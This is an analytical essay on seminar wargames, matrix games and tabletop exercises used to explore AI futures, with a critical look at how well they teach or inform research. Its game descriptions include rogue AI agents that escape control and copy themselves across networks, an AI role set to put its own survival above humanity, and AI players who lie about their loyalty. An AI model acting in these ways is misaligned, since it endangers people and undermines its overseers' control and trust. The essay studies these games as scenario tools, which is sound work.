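# Seminar wargames and matrix games as a way of generating AI scenarios

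## What seminar games, matrix games and AI-futures games are

In a strategy game about artificial intelligence, players take the roles of governments, AI companies, publics and sometimes the AI itself, and decide how to respond to a situation. Someone works out the consequences of their choices, the players react, and after a few rounds the group has a story. Organisers often write the story up as a scenario, a description of one way the development of advanced AI might go. "AI-futures games" is a convenient name for all games of this kind.

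These games come from military wargaming, but they don't have to involve armies. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* defines a wargame as a representation of conflict or competition in which people make decisions and respond to the consequences, in a setting where it is safe to fail. A simulated negotiation over chip exports would qualify, but a computer running battles against itself would not, because no person makes any decisions.

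In these games, a *turn* is one cycle of decisions and results, and it represents a span of simulated time that may be one week or two years. *Adjudication* is deciding what happens as a result of players' actions. The *facilitator* runs the session and, in most AI-futures games, also adjudicates, while large military games have separate umpires for that. A *playthrough* is one complete run of a game.

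### One cyberattack in three formats

The main formats are easiest to tell apart when applied to a single case. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise from RAND, the American policy research organisation, in which a cyberattack hits driverless cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants across the United States. Twenty-six people die in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who carried out the attack. A week later, it turns out to have been AI agents outside anyone's control, which are spreading through networks worldwide and taking over factories.

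RAND runs this as a *tabletop exercise*, a short discussion-based session around a prepared situation. *Tabletop exercises*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the format's use in emergency planning, where members of a response team meet to talk through who would do what. RAND's players act as the cabinet-level committee that advises the American president on national security. They hear a briefing, argue about whether China, terrorists or a machine is to blame, and recommend a course of action. Whatever they recommend, they then get the second briefing, with the news about the rogue agents.

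The same attack could be played as a *seminar game*, in which teams with assigned roles decide what to do, mainly by talking, and a facilitator says what happens as a result. One team plays Washington, another Beijing, and a third the company whose model the agents run on. Washington asks Beijing to help lock down the networks. Beijing suspects a trick and puts its forces on alert. The company doesn't share its logs. The facilitator considers the three decisions together and announces, for example, that the lockdown has failed because data wasn't shared. The next turn starts from that outcome, so if Beijing had been more trusting, all the teams would have faced a different situation in the second week.

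A *matrix game* would slow down at each of those moves. A player states an action and the reasons it would succeed, others give reasons against, and the strength of the arguments determines the odds. Suppose the company's player declares that the firm cuts the agents off from its servers, and argues that the firm holds the access keys and that the agents need a great deal of computing power. Beijing's player objects that the agents copied themselves to machines elsewhere days ago. The umpire might settle on a one-in-three chance, and someone rolls a die. Those copies became part of the game's world because a player thought of them during play and the group found them believable.

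People who run games use these names inconsistently. NATO Allied Command Transformation treats the seminar game as structured discussion with no formal adjudication, whereas the Australian Defence Force's *Adjudication*, background notes for a 2020 wargaming course, has the facilitator decide outcomes where no rules exist. The Australian usage suits AI-futures games better, since someone nearly always has to decide what happened. "Tabletop exercise" is an even looser term. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a game in which players' choices change everything that comes after. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also use "matrix game" in a second sense, for games that score actions on an actual matrix according to the resources behind them, with no mention of argument.

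So a game's label reveals little about how it works. It is more useful to ask whether a player's decision changes the next turn and, if so, who or what determines the change. The NATO publication makes a similar point when it says that most attempts to classify wargames really classify ways of adjudicating them.

### From Kriegsspiel to the Cold War

Wargamers have argued about adjudication since the nineteenth century. The Prussian *Kriegsspiel* ("war game") of 1824 tested officers' staff work and grasp of tactics. According to the handbook of Wargame Developments, a society of wargame designers, the two sides sat in separate rooms with their maps while an umpire in a third room worked out the results from a complex set of rules. In this form, called *rigid* Kriegsspiel, rules, tables and dice determine the outcome. Umpires found it laborious, and after 1870 they came to prefer *free* Kriegsspiel,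 in which the umpire hears both sides' plans and rules on the outcome from precedent, experience and his own judgement.

Wargame Developments favours free play. It argues that no rulebook can give a sound probability for every conceivable situation, so an umpire who considers the particular situation in detail will be more realistic. Critics usually object that the results then depend on one person's whims and that no other group can repeat the game. The society replies that written rules also reflect someone's whims, but that person isn't present. This reply has some merit, but players can read and dispute a rulebook before they start, and they can't do that with rulings the umpire has yet to make. The umpire's experience also counts for less when the subject is AI. A Prussian officer ruling on a river crossing in the 1870s had a recent war to draw on, but nobody has experienced the kind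 of AI that these games are mostly about.

After the Second World War, the free approach moved from battlefields to diplomacy. In the mid-1950s Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier, social scientists at RAND, ran political games in which teams of specialists played governments, and a team of referees ruled on their moves and introduced events outside any government's control. They kept formal rules to a minimum because they doubted that anyone could usefully quantify world politics. Most AI-futures games still use this format. Crisis games also share some of their origins with written scenarios. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount that in the 1960s analysts were gaming nuclear catastrophes while the strategist Herman Kahn was pioneering scenario analysis at RAND.

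Matrix games came later. The designer Chris Engle devised them as an alternative to rule-heavy games, and the Australian Defence Force dates them to the early 1990s. Engle's format falls between rigid and free play because it uses an umpire and dice, but the umpire must listen to the players before setting the odds. Professional wargamers adopted it. The NATO authors generally advise against naming game types, but they make an exception for matrix games because the format is well established and fairly easy to adapt.

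### The AI games

In July 2017, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford tried out an AI strategy role-play with Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). It was the first of the role-plays that led to the game *Intelligence Rising*. CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page says the session had three players and "did not end well".

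For about two years, Avin and his collaborators continued to run the game with hardly any rules. Players chose their own roles and did whatever they could think of in the time, and the facilitator told them the results. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports more than 30 events with between three and 70 people. With so much freedom, the stories varied too widely for the researchers to identify patterns. A five-day design workshop in Oxford in late summer 2019 produced the first complete structured version, with two teams playing states and two playing technology companies.

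That game is **Intelligence Rising**. Most of the examples in later sections come from three families of games, of which this is the first. Players run states and technology firms in a race towards *radically transformative AI*, the game's term for AI with effects on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. A session takes about four hours, usually with four to twelve players, and each turn represents two years. Three facilitators ran 43 of these games between September 2020 and July 2024. A charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, has looked after Intelligence Rising since 2022.

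In **the AI Futures Project's exercise**, players take roles such as the American president, the head of a leading AI company and the AI systems. The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group that in 2025 published *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI development over the following few years. According to a teaching walkthrough of *AI 2027*, roughly 25 tabletop exercises informed the scenario, so it is probably the best-known piece of writing based partly on such games.

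**RAND's Day After AGI exercises** include the cyberattack described above. By one common definition, AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Each exercise puts ten to sixteen people in a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. It takes two hours and needs no preparation, so that RAND can repeat it with many different groups. RAND used to call these games and now mostly calls them "exercises" in its reports, but its web page is still titled *"Day After" AGI Games* and refers to hundreds of simulations.

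The Day After format spread in 2026. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, April 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, built around the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, July 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in each of which fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members. RAND Europe developed these sessions with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Other think tanks run similar crisis exercises. *Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes one that begins with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI lab.

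AI companies have started as well. In October 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms were privately gaming out the public and political backlash to an AI catastrophe. They expect that the catastrophe would most likely be a cyberattack. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that teams there prepare by working through a range of potential scenarios; Anthropic declined to comment. It is unclear from her article whether these sessions have roles, turns or an umpire, so they may be closer to ordinary contingency planning than to games.

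### What play adds to a written scenario

In a scenario with a single author, every government acts on that person's picture of the world, and the author knows what each will do, so Beijing's moves can't come as a surprise. In Intelligence Rising, each team commits to its actions for the turn without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves them all at once. The teams want different things, so their plans collide in ways none of them intended. A well-informed author could, however, write up the rogue-agent attack in a few days, and the result would probably read better than the record of a game.

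Avin and colleagues argue that when several actors each have a large and unclear set of options, one expert finds it too hard to think past a linear story, while role-play lets the interactions happen. They take three conditions under which the method suits a problem from the policy scholar Edward Parson: the outcome depends on the interacting decisions of several parties, nobody knows the available choices well, and large organisations may have to work together. They add two conditions from the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, that big changes are likely and that the decision makers are in conflict. AI strategy meets all five conditions. In a chapter comparing ways to explore AI futures, Avin (2024), who designed a role-play game himself, called participatory methods such as role-play perhaps the most promising, provided they are realistic, integrative and driven by data.

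The argument applies more weakly to some games than to others. RAND's committee members speak for different departments, but they all advise the same president, and their adversary exists only in the script. RAND's staff write the crisis, and the players respond to it. In Intelligence Rising, real people play the rivals, but everything they do still passes through the facilitator. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the three facilitators whose games they analyse also helped to design the game, and so push its stories in particular directions, explicitly and implicitly. A played scenario has more authors than a written one, but the facilitator still writes most of it.

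Anyone learning from such a scenario therefore has to ask what the game's rules emphasized and what they obscured. With two-year turns, players can follow a long race between companies but will hardly notice trouble that lasts a week. RAND's format has the opposite bias, showing short crises better than long races.

It is harder to say whether anything that happens in a game is evidence about the world. Smith and colleagues report that participants in all four runs of the cyberattack exercise called for investment in tracing AI-enabled attacks to their source. This may well be good advice, but the exercise withheld the attacker's identity throughout the first turn and asked players how to respond without it, so the four groups' agreement may reflect something about real crises or only the briefing. Practitioners disagree about how much can be learned from a game. Avin and colleagues write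 that role-play has a record of high forecasting value in other fields, while NATO Allied Command Transformation states that wargames are not predictive and that any insights from them need testing by other means.

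## Deciding whether the game is to teach or to find out, and what play does to participants

A designer has to decide what the game is for before choosing roles or writing rules. Avin and colleagues treat this as the first task in planning, and list the options as training, education, exploring futures or a mix. Suppose the game is about an AI company that must decide whether to delay releasing a model that has done badly on its safety tests. An organiser who wants civil servants to understand why companies release such models anyway can add an impatient investor and a rival six weeks behind, and the players will almost certainly choose not to delay. The same set-up would spoil the game for an organiser who wants to find out whether companies would do this, because it more or less determines the answer.

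### Four kinds of research game

In 2020, Elizabeth Bartels, who has co-directed RAND's Center for Gaming, divided games that inform policy into four types. Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise them, and the delayed release can illustrate each.

In a **system exploration** game, the organiser tries to draw out experts' mental models of a problem and how it may develop. People who have worked in AI labs, regulators and investment funds play through the delay, and the organiser compiles what each of them thinks will follow from it.

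An **alternative conditions** game compares decisions made in different circumstances. The organiser runs the session several times, with the rival six weeks behind in half the runs and a year behind in the rest, and checks whether the company's choice changes.

In an **innovation** game, players look for options that break with current practice. A player might propose that the company let its rival's engineers inspect the model in return for a joint delay. One good idea makes the session worthwhile, even if no other group thinks of it.

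In an **evaluation** game, the organiser judges players' actions against a standard set in advance, such as whether the company warned the regulator before the model reached customers.

Most AI-futures games resemble the first type. Few come near the second, which needs repeated runs with a single deliberate change between them. The designers of Intelligence Rising made a significant change in 2023 by adding a "Policy Tree" of measures for governing advanced AI. But ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier and players were arriving with different ideas about AI, so nobody could tell whether a difference between earlier and later games came from the Policy Tree or from the players' new ideas.

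The organiser's question also limits what a game can produce. According to *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, a War on the Rocks guide for officials who commission games, broad questions tend to produce topics for further analysis, and narrower ones produce specific hypotheses. Either way, the results still need testing after the game.

### Parson's doubts about experiments and lessons

Edward Parson, the policy scholar whose conditions for role-play came up earlier, assessed simulation games in a 1996 book chapter, mostly with environmental policy in mind. A blog post, *Parson: What Can You Learn from a Game?* (2007), describes his verdicts on four uses of such games.

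He thought games unsuitable for most experiments, because organisers can't repeat a complex game under controlled conditions. This is a problem for alternative conditions games. If a company delays its release in one session and not in the next, the reason may be how close the rival was, or that the second group had a more forceful chief executive. Short games with fixed briefings have less of this problem, so RAND's two-hour Day After format is a good candidate for controlled comparison.

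Parson also doubted that games were a good way to instruct decision makers. Anyone who uses a game to instruct assumes that its designers have built in what Parson called "true, important, relatively enduring" insights, and that in practice these matter more than other factors which the participants understand better than the designers do. For example, a minister playing a game about AI races may be able to teach the designers that her government can't pass a law in the time the game allows.

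He saw the most value in prompting creativity and fresh insight, provided participants were free to criticise the simulation itself. That freedom puts them on an equal footing with its designers, unlike in experiments or lessons. He considered a sober debriefing essential, because that is when people discuss the choices nobody made and ask whether the problem was sensible. He also saw promise in the fourth use, combining technical knowledge with politics and economics to get a view of the whole, though few organisers had run games mainly for that purpose.

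An AI-futures game could plausibly serve this last use. Someone who understands chip supply, someone who has worked in a foreign ministry and someone who trains models rarely have to produce a joint account of the same two years. In a game they have to, although whoever talks most may have the most influence on the account.

### Testing AI against the conditions for role-play

AI strategy meets the five conditions that Parson and Armstrong set for role-play, but it meets some better than others.

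AI most clearly meets Parson's first condition, interacting decisions. Whether a company delays its model depends on what it expects its rivals to do, and their decisions depend on what they expect from it. AI also meets his second condition, poorly known choices. Players in the early role-plays that Avin and colleagues ran tried taxing technology companies, breaking them up, luring away their researchers and interfering with their hardware, and no handbook lists these options.

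The third condition, that many complex organisations may have to work together, holds in the real world but much less in the games. In the eight-player version from 2020, each government consisted of a president and a defence chief, and each company of its chief executive and the head of its AI lab. Disputes between a company's board and its staff could not arise unless the players invented them.

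Armstrong requires that people expect large changes, since otherwise a forecaster can extrapolate from the past. Whether AI meets this condition is partly a matter of opinion. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly through the economy, as earlier technologies did, has a decent reason to study those technologies instead of playing a game. The condition therefore already assumes some of what AI-futures games try to make believable. Armstrong's other condition is conflict between the decision makers, and there is plenty of it among the governments and companies competing over AI. Avin and colleagues think such conflict pushes players towards the creative and surprising moves that make role-play worthwhile.

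AI therefore meets these conditions, with reservations. But the conditions only indicate when role-play is likely to do better than an expert thinking alone, which may be a low bar. They also conflict with Parson's requirement for instruction, because large expected changes are a reason to explore by role-play but also make a lesson built into a game less likely to last.

This problem has already arisen with Intelligence Rising. Its designers centred the game on big firms, and included Microsoft mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, assuming that the partnership would last. By 2025 Gruetzemacher and colleagues had listed the focus on big firms among the game's limitations, because small start-ups were developing the most innovative AI. A civil servant who learned from a 2021 session that giant companies would lead the race would soon have had to revise that view.

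### Where teaching and research pull apart

In an article on military education, Bartels describes how a teacher's control over a game affects what students can get from it. The most tightly controlled are "mini-games" such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They last 10 to 15 minutes, and because the teacher has fixed every option, students learn the intended concept but contribute little of their own. An AI version could have two companies choose between racing and waiting, with payoffs that reward whichever company races. It would teach the logic of a race quite well but provide no evidence that real companies face those payoffs.

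Open role-play is at the other end. Students bring in their own knowledge and learn from one another, but the teacher can't check everything they tell each other. Bartels warns of a very real chance that students will come away firmly believing things that aren't correct. She therefore thinks role-play suits inexperienced groups less well and generally needs follow-up activities to correct mistakes. An organiser also can't simply move a game from one use to the other. RAND built the strategy game *Hedgemony* for policymakers, and its designers had to carry out a separate project to adapt it for the classroom.

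Intelligence Rising's designers have claimed both aims from the start. In their 2025 article, Gruetzemacher and colleagues say the game is meant to explore plausible AI futures and raise awareness of catastrophic risks. Later in the article they call it "primarily designed for pedagogical purposes" but still useful for exploration, because players can try almost anything. CSER is more explicit about the teaching. It lists three functions, the first two of which are to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible" and to pass on lessons from research on AI governance. The third is the only research function, and it is to study how the players themselves think about complex and adversarial situations.

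Problems arise when people treat the results of a game of this kind as findings about the world. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that the Intelligence Rising project "validates growing alarm" that runaway competition will lead to reckless adoption of unsafe technology. But the competition was an input to the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues state that the game deals specifically with conditions resembling a race between four or more powerful players, so a race was almost certain to occur in play.

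The recklessness is a better candidate for a finding, because the designers left it up to the players. In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy radically transformative AI the option of waiting. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players knew about those concerns and had spent the game discussing them. This is excellent for teaching, since players can't easily blame the rules for a choice they made themselves, but it is at most suggestive as research. After nearly four hours, a team may just want to see what the AI does, and a real board of directors wouldn't share that motive.

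A designer who wants to find out whether competition makes companies reckless needs a game in which they could turn out not to be. Some sessions would need a weak rival or none, and the rules would have to let a cautious company do well. The organisers would also write down beforehand what result would count against their view, and publish the sessions in which everyone behaved sensibly. A designer who wants to teach that competition makes companies reckless has no reason to do this, because a workshop in which the companies agree to wait may make participants think there was nothing to worry about.

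One organisation can still use games both to teach and to find things out if it keeps the two aims separate. Bartels's example is the US Naval War College, where students' games between the world wars influenced the tactics of the Pacific war. The new ideas came from running games repeatedly with different scenarios, roles and rules, while a permanent staff compared the results and did further research between runs. To the students it would have looked like an ordinary class. Intelligence Rising has the repetition, with 43 games run, but its published findings come from a structured exercise in which its three senior facilitators pooled their impressions.

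### What players appear to learn

Gruetzemacher and colleagues had the impression that playing can greatly change players' beliefs, which surprised them. In their view, it made it normal to talk about AI transforming the world, a subject that can seem too speculative for a professional setting. They also thought that many players came to appreciate how easily others can thwart a good plan, and to take cybersecurity and computing power more seriously. People who arrived confident about how AI would progress seemed to leave more aware of the uncertainty.

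The facilitators describe these as impressions formed during and just after play, and they should be weighed as such. The facilitators noticed that groups began by worrying about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, and moved on to catastrophic risks as the game progressed. A simpler explanation is that the AI systems in the game grew far more powerful over the same turns, and playing well meant responding to that, so the players' beliefs needn't have changed.

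It is easier to show that players enjoy a game than that they learn from it. Avin and colleagues found that most players of the early role-plays wanted to play again and that many wanted to read more about the subject. This matters to anyone recruiting for a workshop, but people can enjoy a game and learn nothing from it, or learn something false.

Better evidence on Intelligence Rising should have come from Lara Mani, a CSER researcher who studies which methods of communicating global catastrophic risks work. She is well qualified to evaluate the game, since her doctoral research explored video games as a way of teaching people about volcanic hazards, according to *Lara Mani*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. The October 2024 preprint of the article by Gruetzemacher and colleagues cited an evaluation by Mani and colleagues as forthcoming. The final version, published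 in February 2025, described survey and interview research as still under way. CSER's page lists questionnaires before and after play, observation during play and assessments by facilitators, with publications to follow "shortly". As of early December 2026, the evaluation does not appear to have come out. Without it, nobody outside the project can tell how many players changed their minds, by how much or in which direction.

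The closest careful measurement comes from climate policy. Haug, Huitema and Wenzler (2011), in *Learning through games?*, studied an exercise in which policymakers and experts worked on how European countries should share the burden of future climate policy. They looked for three kinds of learning: cognitive (new or reorganised knowledge), relational (better understanding of other participants and more trust in them) and normative (changes in values or goals). Among other measures, they had participants draw concept maps, which are diagrams of the ideas a person associates with a problem and the links between them, before and after the exercise. Comparing the two maps can reveal a change that the participant hasn't noticed or wouldn't think to mention.

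Haug and colleagues measured participants before and after play and found limited evidence of learning, most of it cognitive and relational. One possible explanation is that policymakers and experts already know a good deal about their own field, so an exercise may add little, while newcomers to AI might learn more from four hours of play. Another is that games generally teach less than the people running them believe. The study can't show which explanation is right, but it is a reason to give less weight to the enthusiasm of facilitators who have no such measurements.

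A student game about AI ethics had similarly mixed results. Staff at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences surveyed players after piloting a *megagame*, a large game in which many players form teams in one room. Only about half agreed with statements about their awareness of environmental risks and other stakeholders' perspectives, and about their understanding of how complex AI ethics is. Most of the rest were neutral. The organisers concluded that the pilot hadn't achieved all its learning objectives. Several players had been unsure what their goals were, and many complained of too much explanatory text, so they spent some of their attention working out the game. In December 2024 the university ran a full three-hour version with thirty players, including an environmental activist and an investigative journalist as wild cards.

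Players have also written their own accounts. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, played the AI in one of the AI Futures Project's exercises, with about a dozen people around a conference table. He explains that a dice roll decided his character's starting values. The roll went badly for the humans, because his AI, though not evil, would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity if the two conflicted. He valued seeing the situation from the position of a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. In the title of his longer account, he credits the simulation with changing how he thinks about AI risk.

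There is no reason to doubt him, but he wasn't a neutral subject, because he arrived believing that nobody knows how to make AI systems behave as their makers want. In the exercise, AI also advanced at the pace forecast in *AI 2027* whatever anyone did, so playing could help him think about what to do if that forecast came true, but not judge whether it would. Other players' published accounts of AI games tend to dwell on how much fun they had, but people who were bored or unconvinced probably don't write accounts.

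The role a person plays may also matter. Avin and colleagues cite an experiment by Cyert, March and Starbuck in which people given identical data made significantly different forecasts depending on the role they were playing. They also cite research showing that role-players interpret the same briefing in ways that suit their side. Someone who plays the head of an AI company might therefore leave with a different view of regulation from the person who played the regulator in the same game.

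### Imagining an outcome makes it seem likelier

Thinking through an event can make people judge it more likely, even when they learn nothing new about it. For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), John S. Carroll asked people before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. People who imagined a candidate winning thought his victory more likely than did those who imagined his opponent winning. Carroll's explanation was that people judge an event's likelihood partly by how easily it comes to mind, and imagining it makes it come to mind more easily.

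Explaining how something could happen has a similar effect. In his review *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Derek Koehler argued that people temporarily treat an outcome as true in order to explain or imagine it. They then view the problem as if it were, interpret the evidence to fit and search less for alternatives. Some of the extra confidence remains after the task.

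An AI-futures game requires players to do both for hours. They picture a world with radically transformative AI, explain why their plans would work in it, and hear everyone else at the table treat the result as something that has happened. The effect could well be stronger than in Carroll's experiment, but that is a guess until someone tests it on such a game. It would also be hard to distinguish from learning, because in both cases a player arrives thinking an AI catastrophe is far-fetched and leaves thinking it is possible.

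Facilitators may be the people most exposed to a game's influence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that running the games made them significantly more worried about an AI race, and especially about direct military conflict. They also became more accepting of China winning the race, provided that Western states kept their autonomy. They may have learned something from watching almost 200 hours of play, but they had also spent four years imagining wars over AI in a game they designed themselves, and their account gives no way to separate the two influences.

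Defenders of these games can reply that players start by underestimating AI progress, so raising their estimates brings them closer to the truth. They have good evidence of the underestimate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a 2022 tournament in which experts and professional forecasters predicted progress in AI. The forecasts were too low on every question about AI benchmarks and computing power that came due in 2024 or 2025. The game's designers had deliberately made technology advance faster than they themselves expected, and anyone who took that pace seriously would have done better than the forecasters. Avin and colleagues cite an older finding by DeWeerd that readers tend to reject any prediction that doesn't match their own, even though they would accept the same event once it had happened. A few hours of play might overcome that tendency where a report would not.

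This is a fair defence of teaching people that AI may advance quickly, but it doesn't extend to everything else that happens in a game. In around a third of the more recent Intelligence Rising games, a struggle over computing power led China to invade Taiwan and seize its chip factories. Nobody has shown that players underestimate the chance of such an invasion, and if imagining an event makes it seem more likely, their estimates will rise whether or not they should. The defence has also weakened, since the facilitators noticed players arriving with more knowledge of AI risk as the years went by. The 2007 post on Parson's chapter sensibly concludes that getting a decision maker to focus on a neglected threat can be useful, as long as the assessment of the threat is accurate.

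Organisers can counter the effect with little extra work. After the story ends, the facilitator can ask players to explain how the same opening could have led somewhere else, in as much detail as the story they played. Players whose company released its model, for example, would describe a believable path on which it waited. This makes the alternative easier to imagine, which offsets some of the played story's advantage, and it fits easily into the debriefing that Parson already wanted.

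### How to measure what play does

To find out whether a game changes beliefs, an organiser needs a comparison group, because AI is constantly in the news and people also change their minds about AI without playing a game. The organiser could recruit volunteers and randomly assign them to play the game, to spend the same four hours reading and discussing a written scenario with the same content, or to do neither until the study is over. The reading group separates the effect of playing from the effect of the information. Ofcom's *Harnessing the power of serious games to protect people against romance fraud* (2025) describes a broadly similar online trial, in which the British communications regulator tested a game against text with 4,201 adults.

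Everyone answers the same questions before and after. Suppose players' average estimate of the chance of some AI disaster rises from 20 to 35 percent, while the average among people who neither played nor read the material rises from 20 to 26 percent because of a frightening news story. The effect of the workshop is the difference between the two rises, 15 minus 6, or 9 percentage points. If the readers' average also rises by 15 points, the content produced the effect, and reading it would have been enough.

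The choice of questions matters more than their number. Some should be about events that occurred in the game, and others about comparable events that did not. If players' estimates rise only for the events they acted out, imagining those events probably caused the rise. Other questions should have answers within a year, such as whether an AI system will beat a certain benchmark or a certain law will pass, so that the organiser can score the forecasts. If players began by underestimating the probabilities and the game corrected this, their forecasts should be more accurate than the control group's.

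Organisers could also use games now to measure how much a story alone changes players' beliefs about AI. In Adler's session, a dice roll decided whether the AI would put its own survival first. The roll carries no information about real AI, and it is the only systematic difference between players whose AI turned out selfish and players whose AI turned out kind. If the first group later thinks real AI systems are more likely to be misaligned, the gap between the groups would directly measure the story's effect. The organiser would only need to record each roll and send players a questionnaire.

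Such a study needs many games, because people at the same table experience the same story and influence one another. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of participants by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the size of each group and r measures, from 0 to 1, how alike its members' answers are. With eight players per game and a guessed r of 0.3, the divisor is 3.1, so 240 players in 30 games provide about as much information as 77 people questioned separately. Running 30 games would be a large undertaking, since the three facilitators of Intelligence Rising took almost four years to run 43.

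The last round of questions should come about six months later, when the excitement has faded and the organiser can see which changes in belief have lasted. It should also ask what participants have done since the game, for instance whether a civil servant has rewritten a contingency plan or a researcher has moved into AI safety. The organiser will have to follow up with participants who don't reply, since those who got least out of the game are probably the least inclined to answer.

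## Choosing the roles and the people who play them

An actor that nobody plays can enter an AI-futures game only as an event the facilitator introduces. Suppose a start-up releases a model as good as the leading company's. If somebody plays the start-up's founder, she can refuse a buyout, lobby Congress or ask Beijing for chips, and the other players have to respond. If nobody does, the facilitator announces the release, the players adjust, and the start-up does nothing more unless the facilitator thinks of it. But there isn't time for every actor to have a player. In a 30-minute turn, twelve players can each address the table for two and a half minutes, while forty get 45 seconds each.

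### Which actors get a seat

Before Intelligence Rising had fixed rules, its players tried many roles. Avin and colleagues list diplomats, health ministries, weapons makers, advocacy groups, think tanks and the United Nations, among others. The structured game kept four teams: the American and Chinese governments and two technology firms. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that actors who could neither develop advanced AI nor directly govern its development had very few options and seldom changed the course of a game. They suspect this is realistic, because a few companies and states hold most of the power over AI, but they would want more actors in a larger wargame.

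Another designer, D. Scott Phoenix, had the same experience with *The Endgame*, a game for about 40 players previewed in Berkeley. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* reports that the game originally included the European Union, whose players found little to do. The paper gives the reflections of a game designer who played it. That designer is still uneasy about having only two states, because this may presuppose conflict between them, whereas several powers could change sides. This is a fair criticism of Intelligence Rising too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that its blocs typically form along national lines, but players have few other ways to form them when the game has two rival states and technology firms from those same two countries.

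The finding that other teams had little effect also depends on what counts as an effect. A campaign that wins compensation for laid-off workers looks minor next to a race to radically transformative AI. The finding depends on the facilitator too, who decides how much any campaign achieves.

The four-team cast also missed some developers. Start-ups, whose importance the designers underestimated, appeared only as shock events, with no part in the larger story. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also mention the rise of firms such as Mistral and Meta that promote open models, which anyone can download and run. Since Meta is very rich, adding a third rich company would have been enough only if its player had a reason to give models away. A designer could keep a spare seat for whichever outsider becomes important during play, but its player would start late and poorly briefed, after an hour or two of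 watching.

The AI Futures Project chose a wider range of roles. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a notice for one session from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, lists the American government, a leading AI company, China, the press and public, and the AIs. It divides the company into its leadership and its safety team, so the chief executive may have to face a colleague who threatens to resign. The facilitator plays the rest of the world under the name "Reality".

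| Game | Who has a seat | Who appears only through the facilitator, dice or script |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | American and Chinese governments, two technology firms | Voters, start-ups, other countries, the AI |
| AI Futures Project's exercise, as run in Montréal | American government, an AI company's leadership and safety team, China, press and public, the AIs | Everyone else |
| RAND's cyberattack exercise | Members of a committee advising the American president | China, AI companies, the rogue AI agents |
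| *The Endgame* | AI companies, American and Chinese governments, investors, the public, the AI | The European Union, after the first version |

The public is hard to represent with a player, because one person can't behave like millions. In *The Endgame*, three players formed a team called "The Public", complained for two rounds and then seem to have launched a coup against the American government. The designer who described the game suggests having a crowd of spectators vote, found companies and start movements, or giving individual players the roles of labour or anti-AI leaders. The first option needs a large room and more staff, and the second assumes that the public has already organised itself. Intelligence Rising avoids the problem by using dice rolls to decide American elections every second turn, with unemployment and unrest affecting the odds, so voters can remove a president but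 can't make demands.

### What a cast of animal advocates brought out

In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal-advocacy movement met in Warsaw for a three-hour game. The organisers had adapted the AI Futures Project's exercise and rewritten the opening around farming. They gave players roles that matched their expertise, in governments, AI labs, meat companies, alternative-protein companies, advocacy groups, funders and the media. The game opened with China introducing Golden Wing, an AI-run system for raising caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa.

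This cast produced events that would be unlikely in a game with four teams racing to build AI. Vegan employees of a major AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming. The strike worked briefly, but then American labs developed AGI, the company no longer needed the strikers, and the government ordered it to fire them. Other lab employees who had become very rich gave hundreds of millions of dollars to animal groups. Meat industry lobbyists helped persuade the American government to revoke or freeze the non-profit status of some of those groups.

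The European Union also mattered, because it blocked imports of Golden Wing chicken and China offered a cage-free version to get into the market. In *The Endgame* the EU's players had almost nothing to do, probably because that game gave them no valuable market to close. Whether an actor seems powerless can depend as much on the game's subject as on the actor's real-world power.

Even so, the Warsaw game ended like an earlier run, with the United States and China close to war and animal welfare forgotten. Some players concluded that their movement was running out of time. But the organisers had based both runs on an exercise about an AI race between those two countries, which could explain why both ended the same way. The organisers said afterwards that they would make players spend more of their actions on animals. That would keep the game on its subject, but it would also hide how readily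 governments drop animal welfare in a crisis, which was the most useful thing the advocates saw.

### Playing the AI

Nobody plays the AI in Intelligence Rising. A team that deploys radically transformative AI rolls dice to find out whether it is safe, so the AI can cause a bad ending but can't lie or make deals before then. The AI Futures Project has someone play the AI. That player can lie, make deals, cause a bad ending, and answer when the president asks whether the AI is loyal.

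In the session that Adler described, a dice roll set the AI player's goals, and in a later game the player drew them from a range that included aligned goals, misaligned goals and mixtures of the two. Choosing at random is sensible when nobody knows what values a real system would have, and it keeps the other players guessing. But the organisers still set the odds. If four faces of a six-sided die give a misaligned AI, about two-thirds of games will have one, and the number of games that end badly will largely reflect that choice. Organisers could publish the odds and report each roll with the story of its game, but regular players would then learn the odds and adjust their play to them.

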